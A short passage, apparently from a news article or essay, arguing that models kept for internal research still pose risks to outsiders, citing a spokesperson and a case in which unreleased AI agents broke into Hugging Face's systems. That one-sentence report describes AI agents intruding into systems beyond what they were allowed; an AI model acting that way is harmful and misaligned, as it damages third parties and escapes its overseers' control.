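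Anthropic's spokesperson also said, correctly, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not been released to anyone. A company that uses its best model only internally, for research or to build the next one, may still endanger outsiders, so its executives need to justify training and using the model as well as selling it.
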